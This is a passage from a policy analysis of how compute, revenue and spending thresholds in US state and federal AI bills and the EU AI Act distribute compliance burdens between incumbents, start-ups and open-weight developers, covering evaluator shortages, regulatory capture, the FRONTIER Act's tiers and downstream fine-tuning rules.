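Suppose three evaluators can each complete four reviews a year, and each developer needs a risk report reviewed every six months. Five developers need ten reviews a year, which is within the evaluators' capacity of 12. Ten developers need 20, so eight go undone. An incumbent can pay an evaluator to reserve time for it, while a newcomer joins the back of the queue. More frequent reviews make the shortage worse. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* describes a Massachusetts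 proposal for independent evaluations every four months, three times as often as the annual audit in Illinois.

The newsletter Amuse on X argues that a company with $5 billion in revenue can keep a scarce assessor on retainer while a laboratory of 12 engineers cannot. That is a reasonable worry about assessors in general, but the FRONTIER Act wouldn't require the 12 engineers to hire one because, as the newsletter acknowledges, it reserves licensed assessment for very large developers. The firms more likely to suffer are those that have just become large enough to need an audit.

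A queue does the most damage if a developer can't release its model until someone has reviewed it. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports that in August Sacks called such a system a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He was criticising a proposed industry regulator similar to FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, and said the new body would test and approve models before release.

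According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model under the leaked bill. There would therefore be no general queue for approval. The framework could still cause delays indirectly, because a missing evaluation is among the violations for which an agency could stop a developer from deploying further models. A start-up that missed its review because every evaluator was busy could be prevented from releasing its next model.

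Lawmakers can shorten the queue by making it easier to become an evaluator, but they may get worse evaluations. Stanciuc reports that evaluators under the draft bill could certify themselves, without a licence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that they would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Cheap, quick checks would help small developers as well as incumbents, but they would make the bill weaker on safety. The FRONTIER Act instead has the Commerce Department license evaluators. It also requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to check every year whether there are enough evaluators.

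Another possible remedy in Anthropic's framework is for agencies to rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. This would prevent incumbents from reserving all of the best evaluators, but it wouldn't create more of them.

### Existing practice as the legal standard

An incumbent pays less for a rule that requires what it already does. If E is the part of the required work that a developer was paying for before the law, its new burden is:

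Extra burden = (F − E) / R

F/R alone understates the incumbent's advantage when the incumbent already does some of the required work. If F is again $2 million, an incumbent with $20 billion in revenue that already does $1.8 million of that work pays an extra $200,000, or 0.001% of revenue. A developer with $600 million in revenue that starts from nothing pays the full $2 million, or 0.33%.

This happened to some extent in California. McKay notes in *Anthropic backs California's New AI safety Bill, SB 53* that many leading laboratories already published the safety frameworks and transparency reports that the bill made mandatory. Illinois then added audits, and Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* takes the endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic as a sign that the largest companies didn't expect compliance to be onerous. That is probably right, but the endorsements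 are weaker evidence of how onerous compliance would be for a company that has just passed $500 million in revenue and has no safety team.

The size of this advantage depends on the details of the rule. California lets each developer write its own safety framework, so a newcomer can write a simpler one that fits its business. Anthropic's framework specifies more. Every six months, a developer must summarise its models' capabilities in each of the four risk categories, explain which threats it tracks and assess the risk that remains after its safeguards. A company with a safety team can do this routinely, while a newcomer would have to learn how.

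One part of Anthropic's framework helps incumbents more directly. It would require covered developers to monitor for unauthorised distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. It would also create channels for them to report attempts to the government and to each other. Distillation lets a rival catch up at much lower cost, and Hindustan Times' *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have accused some Chinese developers of it. Monitoring has a safety rationale, because a distilled copy may lack the original's safeguards, but it would also benefit the leading companies commercially.

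### Raising rivals' costs

None of these mechanisms requires an incumbent to want the rule, but "Raising Rivals' Costs" (1983), by the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman, explains why it might. It shows that a dominant firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure raises its rivals' costs enough. The rivals sell less or charge more, which lets the dominant firm raise its price or win their customers. Unlike in a price war, the dominant firm doesn't have to lose money until its rivals give up. A mandatory product standard is one of the paper's examples.

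In the simplest case, where the incumbent's sales volume stays the same, it gains if:

Δp × q > F

Here Δp is the rise in its price and q is the quantity it sells. If its revenue is $20 billion and F is $2 million, it breaks even with a price rise of 0.01%. The incentive therefore exists even if the rule has only a tiny effect on competition.

But F is a fixed cost, so it doesn't change what a rival spends to serve one more customer. A rival that pays F and stays in the market therefore has little reason to raise its prices. The incumbent gains only if F keeps some rivals out or leads them to train fewer or weaker models. Delays and evaluations that recur with every release may help the incumbent more, because they raise the cost of each new model.

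If the size test exempts start-ups and the incumbent pays F, the incumbent's costs rise relative to theirs, which is the opposite of the strategy Salop and Scheffman describe. That strategy could then work only against companies just large enough to be covered. An incumbent that wanted to burden start-ups would leave out the size test, so Anthropic's decision to include one in June is evidence against Sacks's account of its motives. Dropping the test from the bill would be evidence for his account.

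### Capture and who writes the rules

George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example to keep newcomers out. A few firms with a lot at stake can organise and lobby, while each member of the public loses too little to make opposing the regulation worthwhile.

AI companies are well placed to influence regulation because lawmakers need to know how to test advanced models, and much of that expertise is inside the companies they want to regulate. Anthropic drafted its own bill. OpenAI proposed a federal framework in June 2026 that includes what *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) calls a "reverse federalism", which would codify recent and pending state laws. Vishal Misra, a computing dean at Columbia University, told the Hindustan Times that Anthropic's public warnings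 create fear, which "gives them leverage to get regulations done in their favor".

Sacks extends the charge to the evaluators. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces a September post in which he said METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". He also accused Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting such evaluators to police "competitors who aren't even at the frontier". On paper, the framework addresses this by barring evaluators from having a financial interest in the developer and requiring them to certify their independence. The draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, which leaves more room for the conflicts Sacks describes.

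However, Stigler's theory doesn't predict that the largest firms always win. He observed that small firms have more influence in politics than their market share would give them, and pointed to American oil import quotas, which favoured small refiners. Revenue tests in AI laws look like a similar concession. Start-ups also have powerful allies. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backs the American Innovators Network, which opposed the Illinois bill, according to Transformer.

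The clearest benefit to Anthropic in its own bill may be the limits on the government's power to block models, rather than any effect on start-ups. The government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent catastrophe, meaning over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Only the Commerce Department could ask a court to do so, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. CNA reports that Washington had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. The limits would most help the companies whose models the government is most likely to stop. Safety advocates objected to them, and capture theory explains them better than it explains the 10^25 threshold.

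### Anthropic's reply and the incumbents that objected

Anthropic has answered the charge of regulatory capture several times in general terms. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that after Sacks's attack in October 2025, co-founder Jack Clark wrote that simple rules with thresholds protecting start-ups could benefit "the entire ecosystem". MEXC's *CEO Anthropic membantah 'klaim tidak akurat' dari czar AI Trump David Sacks*, an Indonesian report, quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that Anthropic works with tens of thousands of start-ups and that harming them would make no sense for the company. This is a good commercial reason not to hurt start-ups that buy Anthropic's models, but it doesn't apply to those that train competing ones.

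In August 2026 Amodei wrote, more broadly, that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). The framework's size test supports this claim, but its distillation provisions support it less.

Anthropic has been less direct about the 10^25 threshold. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, replied to critics of the leaked bill in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He addressed preemption (federal law overriding state laws), the power to block models, the level of harm that triggers that power, and whether the bill reflected the summer's safety incidents, but not the compute threshold. The obvious reply to Sacks is that the size test excludes start-ups, and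 Anthropic could make that reply convincing by publishing a bill that contains such a test.

Every law of this kind also burdens incumbents, because they usually cross a compute threshold first and a size test leaves them with most of the duties. In the three states, only large developers face civil penalties, and Anthropic's framework would scale penalties with global revenue. An incumbent would also lose more from a court order stopping its leading model than from competition with a slightly stronger start-up.

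Several incumbents have acted as if they expected compute thresholds to hurt them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. The Decoder reports that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, and that OpenAI said it could "live with it" only after the bill had passed. If thresholds reliably hurt rivals more than incumbents, most incumbents should have welcomed these bills.

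Critics can respond that a company may fight a strict law and then support a mild one that mostly requires what it already does. OpenAI's later endorsement of the Illinois bill is consistent with that account, but OpenAI may also have found the duties acceptable, so an endorsement alone is weak evidence of motive. The terms of a bill are better evidence, especially whether it has a size test and how many evaluators it would take to meet its deadlines.

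## The case for triggers based on company size, spending or use

A compute threshold, with or without a company-size test, puts no obligations on a developer until one of its training runs is large enough. Three rival proposals use different triggers. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wants to base compliance requirements on revenue. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan want to regulate whole companies that qualify based on their AI spending. The third proposal, which a16z also supports, is to regulate how people use AI but not how it is developed.

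### Revenue thresholds and "Little Tech"

*To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) argues that lawmakers often mean to exempt start-ups but choose tests that fail to do so. The paper presents the position of a16z, which has invested in many start-ups and calls them "Little Tech". It objects that compute and cost thresholds measure how a company built its model, since a very small team can build an expensive one. It favors revenue because a company with enough customers can afford lawyers and auditors.

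They also think compute thresholds go out of date too quickly. In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, a recorded conversation between the two, Appenzeller says that AI chips became about 1,000 times faster in ten years and calls any fixed number in a law a "time bomb". If the next decade brought the same gain at the same rental price, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $190,000 instead of $190 million. That probably overstates the fall, because newer chips rent for more. But even a tenfold fall would cut the cost to $19 million, which many start-ups could pay.

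Appenzeller and Perault object to training-cost thresholds because it is unclear whose costs to count. If one developer spends $10 million improving a model on which another spent $40 million, the improved model cost either $10 million or $50 million, and its developer may not know how much the other spent. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that when DeepSeek made one of its models by fine-tuning Meta's Llama, the final run cost under $1,000 and the research behind the model, at both companies, cost close to $1 billion.

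Revenue is easier to attribute, because companies already keep accounts of it. But a revenue test can be very strict or very lenient, depending on where the cutoff is set. Appenzeller and Perault object to a Colorado proposal with a $5 million cutoff because it would cover many start-ups. They are more favourable to a Texas proposal with a $100 billion cutoff, and to the $550 billion cutoff in a federal bill on competition between online platforms. A $100 billion cutoff would exempt not only every start-up but also an AI laboratory with $20 billion in revenue, while a large retailer that trained a model would have to comply.

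Appenzeller and Perault also treat revenue as a sign of how widely people use a company's AI. AI revenue is such a sign, but total revenue, which the state laws count, is a weaker one because it may come mostly from groceries or advertising.

### Compute as a cost

Ball criticizes compute thresholds for the incentives they create. In 2024 he compared them with the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law that sets different rules for banks of different sizes. In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, he accepts that those size tiers create incentive problems, but notes that firms generally still want to grow. Compute costs money, so developers want to use less of it even without regulation, and a threshold gives them one more reason to cut it.

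His evidence was the speed at which developers were already cutting. The AI company Cohere had released a model that outperformed the original GPT-4 of a year earlier with about one-eighteenth as many parameters. Researchers at Sakana AI, a Japanese company, had merged existing open models into a better one with very little new training. Ball concluded that lawmakers would face two bad options:

- They could raise the threshold as the largest models grow. It would then cover only the richest companies, while smaller ones soon reached the same capabilities below it.
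- They could leave it at 10^26 FLOP. It would then cover more and more of the industry as compute got cheaper.

The largest developers have not reduced their training runs since then. EconoTimes puts leading models in late 2026 at roughly 10^27 FLOP, ten times the American threshold, so these companies seem to have used their efficiency gains to train bigger models. Ball's argument is stronger for the companies behind them, which can match last year's leading model with less compute and may never cross the threshold. This helps small developers who want to avoid regulation, but it weakens the claim that the threshold separates dangerous models from safe ones.

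### Regulating the company

A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed an alternative. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, their paper for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that a law on the most advanced AI should apply to large developers rather than to particular models. The law might cover companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research and development, or on compute. They expected five to ten American firms to be working at this level.

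Part of the argument is that training compute has become a worse guide to capability. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that when progress came mainly from bigger training runs, regulators could track chips and energy and roughly predict how capable a new model would be. But OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, did better the longer it was allowed to "think" about a question, so its abilities depended partly on compute used after training. The smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

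Training compute has also become harder to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask, for example:

- whether to count compute that a developer used to generate training data;
- whether to count a failed run twice if the developer restarts it from an earlier point;
- what counts as training if a model keeps learning after release;
- whether a small model should qualify because a larger, regulated model helped to invent its design.

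Each state could answer differently, and developers could exploit the answers to stay just under the threshold. A spending test avoids most of these problems. It adds up the cost of failed runs, experiments and generated data across the company, so nobody has to assign those costs to particular models.

Entity-based regulation could also cover risks that don't come from any one model, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system or a rival stealing an unpublished training method. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, partly because their products change quickly.

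The argument against a spending trigger is that spending is hard to define. A company with a cloud business, for example, would have to work out how much of each data centre it uses for AI research. By contrast, *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes compute as relatively straightforward to define, measure and verify.

Ball's 2024 argument also applies to his own proposal, though probably less strongly, because research spending is a cost too. A developer that saves $50 million on one training run is likely to spend it on more experiments, so its total research budget would stay about the same. But a company that cheaply copied others' methods could build a capable model and stay below a spending threshold.

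### Regulating uses

In their conversation, Appenzeller and Perault argue that governments should regulate harmful uses, whatever the company's size or revenue. They say people with bad intentions can get powerful open models from abroad, including from China, so rules on American developers do little to stop them. Steven Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, considers regulation of AI applications broadly feasible and already under way, but he says governments trying to control development at the global frontier face a severe verification problem.

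Rules triggered by use shift compliance costs from model developers to their customers. If a law required bias tests for any AI system that screens job applicants, the company that trained the underlying model might owe nothing, while a start-up selling the screening software would have to pay for the tests. A large competitor would have to pay too, but unless the law exempted small firms, the tests would take up a larger share of the start-up's revenue. These rules therefore help model developers of every size, including incumbents, but not necessarily "Little Tech", much of which builds applications.

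Ball and Ramakrishnan think use-based rules can be more onerous than model-based ones, and cite the EU AI Act and similar state bills as examples. Use-based rules can also hurt developers indirectly by discouraging customers from using AI. They work well against ordinary misuse such as identity fraud, though much of that is already illegal. But they don't address some of the worst risks, such as theft of a model's weights, which arise before anyone outside the company uses the model.

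### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, combines a compute threshold with revenue and spending tests. It has three tiers, and a developer in a higher tier must also meet the duties of the lower ones.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP, later fine-tuning included | Transparency report with each new or substantially modified model; incident reports to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and to law enforcement within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
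| Large frontier developer | Also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | Published safety framework; annual independent audit; registration, with a yearly disclosure statement and a fee; summary of internal-use risks every three months, unless the department agrees to another schedule |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | Ongoing assessment by a licensed verification organisation, with a report at least every six months; written response to recommended fixes within 14 days; extra assessments on the department's orders |

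The revenue and spending figures are three-year totals. A company reaches the top tier with average revenue of about $1.7 billion and average spending of about $3.3 billion a year. For the middle tier, the averages are about $17 million and $333 million.

Outside reviewers do different work in the upper two tiers. A large developer's auditor checks whether it followed its own framework, while a very large developer's verification organisation judges whether the framework is good enough. A very large developer can therefore fail even if it has done everything it promised.

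According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, said the bill covers only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models and not start-ups. His description fits the upper two tiers, but the bottom tier has no size test, so a start-up that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP would have to file transparency and incident reports.

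A small company would also face penalties that the state laws reserve for large developers. The bill allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation and counts each day as a separate violation, so publishing a report 30 days late could bring up to $30 million in penalties. The government would probably ask for much less from a company that size, but the bill does not scale the maximum fine to revenue.

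The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend any frontier developer's model over an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the Secretary could renew the final order only with a new finding. A start-up spending $50 million a year would spend about $18 million during 135 days of suspension. The newsletter amuse on X argues that investors and engineers might leave a small developer before the case ended. The power would therefore be harder on small developers than on large ones, although it applies only in emergencies.

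The Commerce Department must review the bill's compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years and may raise but not lower them, with at least 180 days' notice. This gives small developers some protection against a department that wants to extend the rules to more developers. The drawback, which Heim and Koessler identified, is that regulators would need a new act of Congress to cover small models if better methods made them dangerous.

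According to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the bill's predecessor, a June 2026 draft, put its main duties on developers that trained models above 10^26 FLOP and had more than $500 million in annual revenue. The July bill replaced that test with a spending requirement and a much lower revenue threshold, which moved the burden towards well-funded laboratories. A laboratory that earned $30 million a year and spent $1 billion would have avoided the main duties under the June draft but would be a large developer under the July bill. One that earned $600 million a year and spent $200 million would have been covered by the main duties in June but would not be a large developer in July.

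The duties may still change. On 19 November, Trahan outlined revisions that would expand independent verification, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the full revised text was not yet public.

### Four developers under five rules

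The table applies five rules to four invented developers, each with constant revenue and spending over three years. The compute threshold is 10^26 FLOP throughout. The "and" rule covers developers that exceed both that threshold and $500 million in annual revenue, while the "or" rule covers developers that exceed either. The spending rule is a version of Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea, with an assumed cutoff of $1 billion a year on AI development.

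| Developer | Compute only | "And" rule | "Or" rule | Spending only | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich laboratory: 3 × 10^26 FLOP, no revenue, $1.5 billion a year on AI | Covered | Exempt | Covered | Covered | Bottom tier |
| Application company: 10^24 FLOP, $2 billion revenue, $100 million a year on AI | Exempt | Exempt | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Incumbent: 10^27 FLOP, $20 billion revenue, $15 billion a year on AI | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Top tier |
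| Nonprofit publishing its weights: 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, $150 million a year in gifts, $130 million a year on AI | Covered | Exempt | Covered | Exempt | Bottom tier |

The incumbent has to comply under every rule, so the choice of rule only affects how many other developers have to comply. The "and" rule is best for both the laboratory and the nonprofit. It is easy to defend for the nonprofit, because a $2 million compliance cost would be 1.5% of its spending, but harder for the laboratory, because the cost would be about 0.13% of its spending and its model is three times the size of the threshold.

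The "or" rule covers the most developers, but it is a poor fit for the application company, which sells software that runs on other developers' models. That company would have to write a catastrophic-risk framework although it has never trained a large model, while a rival with $400 million in revenue and the same model supplier would have no duties. Lawmakers could fix this by giving such companies different duties, but those duties would amount to rules based on use.

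In this example, spending separates the laboratory from the nonprofit, but neither compute nor revenue does. Anthropic's framework, which uses both AI revenue and research spending, gives the same result. However, only Anthropic's rule would cover a developer above 10^25 FLOP that earned $700 million from AI and spent $400 million on research.

The FRONTIER Act puts the laboratory and the nonprofit in the same tier, even though the laboratory spends more than ten times as much. The laboratory easily meets the $1 billion spending requirement for the middle tier. It stays in the bottom tier only because the bill also requires $50 million in revenue, an amount so low for a company of this kind that meeting it mostly depends on whether the laboratory has started selling.

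### Jumps between tiers

"The Economics of Regulatory Tiering" (1985), by the economists William Brock and David Evans, analyses when regulators should treat small firms more lightly. The core of the argument is that part of the cost of a rule is fixed, while a small firm usually causes less harm. In a simplified form, covering a firm is worthwhile if:

h × q > F + A

Covering a firm is worthwhile only if qh > F + A, where q is the firm's size, h is the harm the rule prevents per unit of size, F is the firm's compliance cost and A is the regulator's cost of supervising it. For example, if F is $2 million, A is $500,000 and the rule prevents one cent of harm per dollar of revenue, covering a firm is worthwhile only above $250 million in revenue.

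Triggers based on company size, spending or use assume that harm grows with the chosen measure. Revenue is a reasonable measure of the risk of misuse by customers, since more customers mean more opportunities for misuse. It is a poor measure of the risk of stolen model weights or accidents during internal use, because a laboratory with no revenue could cause as much damage as an established company. Supporters of revenue tests need to argue either that those risks are small or that other rules deal with them.

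Each tier also gives firms near its threshold a reason to stay below it, but the cost of the FRONTIER Act's added duties is small compared with the spending needed to trigger them. If the middle tier's duties cost $2 million a year, that would be about 0.6% of the $333 million a year that a company must spend to enter it. The top tier's duties would have to cost about $20 million a year to reach the same share of the spending needed to enter that tier.

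The bill's spending test counts security and evaluation as AI development costs, so a developer spending $980 million would cross into the middle tier if it bought $25 million of extra safety testing. Few developers will be that close to the threshold, but Congress could avoid the problem by leaving safety spending out of the total.

### Revenue and spending of affiliates

Counting affiliates' revenue stops a large company from avoiding a rule by training its models in a small subsidiary. California's definition of an affiliate, as CounselStack reproduces it, includes any person controlling, controlled by or under common control with the developer. A minority investor without control is not an affiliate, so a start-up can take billions of dollars from a large technology company without adding that company's revenue to its own. But two start-ups that the same investor controls are affiliates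 and would have to combine their revenues.

Under the state laws, a carmaker's AI subsidiary with ten researchers therefore counts as large once it crosses 10^26 FLOP. The FRONTIER Act would protect it more by also requiring $1 billion of AI spending over three years. But that total includes the whole group's AI work, so $1.2 billion spent on self-driving software would be enough to put the subsidiary in the middle tier.

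The text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It defines an affiliate as an entity that controls or is controlled by another "through an intermediary", or that shares common control with it. Read literally, this definition leaves out a parent that owns the developer directly.

### Revenue that arrives late

A developer can have a dangerous model long before it has much revenue. Suppose a developer starts selling in January 2027 and its monthly revenue grows by the same amount each month, reaching an annual rate of $500 million after 15 months. It earns about $217 million in 2027 and $617 million in 2028. Under the state laws, which look at revenue in the previous calendar year, it becomes a large developer on 1 January 2029, two years after its first sale.

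In an a16z conversation, Appenzeller and Perault mention a company that reached $500 million in annualized revenue in about 15 months with few employees, and worry that California's law would put it in the same tier as Google. The law counts revenue already earned, so such a company would have more time before reaching that tier than their example suggests.

The FRONTIER Act would apply sooner because the totals are checked every month. If it were already in force and the same laboratory had spent $1 billion on AI, the laboratory would join the middle tier on 1 July 2027, after its revenue passed $50 million in June. It would owe a framework and an audit 90 days later. These duties would still start after the training run and any internal use of the model, during which only the bottom tier's duties would apply.

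A revenue test applied to a single AI system delays regulation longer. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a House bill, H.R. 9917, that would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. The bill covers a system only if the compute used to train it cost over $100 million and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Even an established company's newest model would therefore be exempt at first, and might be obsolete by the time the bill covered it.

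Company valuation responds earlier than revenue because investors pay for expected revenue. A proposed National AI Charter Act, which Broadband Breakfast also describes, would require congressional approval for AI companies valued at $1 billion or more. That would avoid the delay, but it would cover many start-ups with no sales, which a16z's revenue test is meant to exempt.

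## The case that open-weight developers carry a heavier burden

Two developers that fall on the same side of every compute, revenue and spending test can still face different costs if one sells access to its model and the other publishes the weights. Many duties in current laws and bills are easiest to meet for a developer that still controls its model after release. An open-weight developer gives up that control, so it has to meet the duties in other ways or do more of the work before release. It may also earn less per user to fund that work.

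### Duties after release

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can read the logs, block an abusive customer, add a filter overnight or switch the model off. Once it publishes the weights, other people can run their own copies, and it can do none of these things to those copies. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a joint letter supporting open weights with 25 signatories, concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

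The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists what providers of systemic-risk models should do. The table shows how publishing a model's weights changes five of these duties.

| Duty in the code | Developer that hosts its own model | Developer that publishes weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the model after release | Can log and analyse prompts and answers | Relies on user reports, bug bounties, and watching forums and software repositories |
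| Keep safeguards working | Can filter prompts and answers, and update the filters | Has to train safeguards into the model, and others can train them out |
| Withdraw or recall a model if its risk is unacceptable | Can switch it off | Can take down the download page, but copies remain |
| Protect the weights from theft | Until it deletes them | Until it publishes them |
| Give outside evaluators free access | Has to set up the access | The published weights provide most of it |

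Safeguards are probably the most expensive item. The code calls for safeguards that hold up against fine-tuning attacks, and for developers to take their release strategy into account. This is difficult for open-weight developers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites research which found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the user doesn't intend it. If tests show that a model gives real help with a biological weapon, a developer that hosts the model can filter the relevant requests, while an open-weight developer might have to remove the dangerous material from its training data and train again. Repeating a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $19 million at October's chip prices.

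Monitoring is less of a problem than it looks because the code accepts cheap methods such as feedback forms and bug bounties, though an open-weight developer will learn less from them than a closed one would. A developer also can't report an incident it never hears about, so the reporting deadlines in the state laws may add little to an open-weight developer's burden, but the state will learn little about incidents involving its models.

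Shutdown duties are the hardest for open-weight developers to meet. H.R. 9917, a House bill, would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, but an open-weight developer can shut down only its own copy. The FRONTIER Act's emergency suspensions have the same limit. An order that bound only the developer would stop it from hosting the model while rival hosts kept selling access.

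### Earning enough to pay for compliance

Anyone with enough chips can sell access to an open-weight model, so the developer usually competes with cloud companies that paid nothing to train it. Suppose customers spend $50 million a year running a model. A closed developer collects all of it, so a fixed compliance cost of $2 million equals 4% of its revenue. If an open-weight developer collects a tenth and other hosts keep the rest, the same cost equals 40% of its revenue.

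The American revenue tests mostly solve this problem. A developer that gives its model away is more likely to stay below $500 million in revenue, and therefore in the lighter tier. European law has no such test. The code of practice lets small and mid-sized companies report in less detail and ask the Commission's AI Office for support, but they still have to assess and reduce the risks.

A developer can earn little from a model without being poor. Meta funds its models with advertising revenue, and Nvidia funds its models with chip sales.

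### Europe's open-source exemption

Below 10^25 FLOP, open-source providers can escape the AI Act's documentation and representative duties, but the European Commission's guidelines define open source narrowly. Publishing the weights isn't enough. A provider loses the exemption if its licence:

- allows only research or non-commercial use;
- forbids redistribution;
- requires a separate licence above a certain number of users;
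- charges businesses while letting academics use the model for free.

Collecting users' personal data in exchange for access also counts as payment, unless the provider uses the data only to keep the model secure. The provider may sell optional support or a premium version, and may forbid uses that seriously threaten public safety. It must also publish the model's architecture and explain the model's capabilities, its limitations and how to run it.

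These conditions exclude some common ways of earning money from open weights. A start-up that charges only its largest commercial users has to choose between that income and the exemption. The choice shouldn't be very hard, though, since the exemption saves it only some paperwork.

Many publishers probably misjudge whether they qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* warns that these "are not blank cheques". *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) looked at models and datasets on the hosting site Hugging Face and found that publishers rarely mention the Act. It suggests this may be partly because they think the exemption covers them. It also cites earlier research which found that fewer than half of the models on the site had a model card, the document that would usually hold the required information.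 Publishers that did mention the Act often claimed to comply, with little explanation of how, or passed responsibility to users.

*Red Teaming AI Policy*, a 2025 paper on ways to avoid the AI Act, warns of "open-washing" by larger companies, in which a firm calls its model open but withholds documentation or restricts the licence. The exemption could then support anti-competitive behaviour. The Commission's conditions, published a month later, rule out at least the restrictive licences.

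The open-source exemption disappears above 10^25 FLOP. *Recital 104* of the EU AI Act says that transparency and an open licence are not sufficient reasons to exempt a model with systemic risk. An open-source developer that uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP spends about $17 million on chip time and must provide a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. If it uses 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, it spends about $21 million and must meet every obligation in the Act's chapter on general-purpose models. A closed developer that crosses the threshold already has the documentation, so the open-source developer has more new work to do.

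### Downstream modifiers

Publishing weights invites other people to change them, and most of those people owe nothing in Europe, because the Commission counts them as providers only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. The fraction is an indicative test, like the 10^23 line. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold:

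- 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about $6 million of chip time, if the original is a systemic-risk model;
- 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or about $63,000, for any other general-purpose model.

A start-up could afford the smaller sum, but a modifier of an ordinary model has to document only its own changes and data. Modifying a systemic-risk model beyond the limit is much more serious, because the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya reads the guidelines as requiring a modifier above the limit to comply at once.

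The test can produce odd results near 10^25 FLOP, because the Commission also counts the compute behind any existing weights a developer builds on. Suppose the original model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that adds 2.5 × 10^24 has used 31% as much, so it isn't a provider, even though the finished model took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. A company that adds 3 × 10^24 has used 37.5% as much, so it becomes a provider. Its total is 1.1 × 10^25, and the law presumes that its model has systemic risk. The extra chip time costs about $1 million.

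The one-third rule helps small firms that adapt open models more than it helps the original developer. Removing a model's safeguards usually takes far less than a third of its training compute, so the person who removes them doesn't become a provider. The Commission explains the rule partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how modifications above the one-third threshold would change the risk. This implies that the provider should foresee smaller modifications and plan for them before release.

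SB 53 has no equivalent fraction, only the cumulative count of original and later training that the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) and Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* both describe. That count is simple if one company does all the training. If another company does the fine-tuning, there are two possible readings:

- The modifier counts only its own compute. Almost nobody who adapts an open model would then reach 10^26 FLOP.
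- The modifier inherits the original total. Anyone who materially modified an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would then be a frontier developer, however little compute they added.

On the broader reading, a retailer with $10 billion in revenue that fine-tuned such a model for customer service would have to write a catastrophic-risk framework. The legislature seems unlikely to have wanted this, but a cautious company might avoid the model anyway, which would hurt the developer that published it. The same doubt arises in New York and Illinois. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, was clearer. According to a California Assembly analysis, it would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $57 million at October's prices.

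### The case for more scrutiny before release

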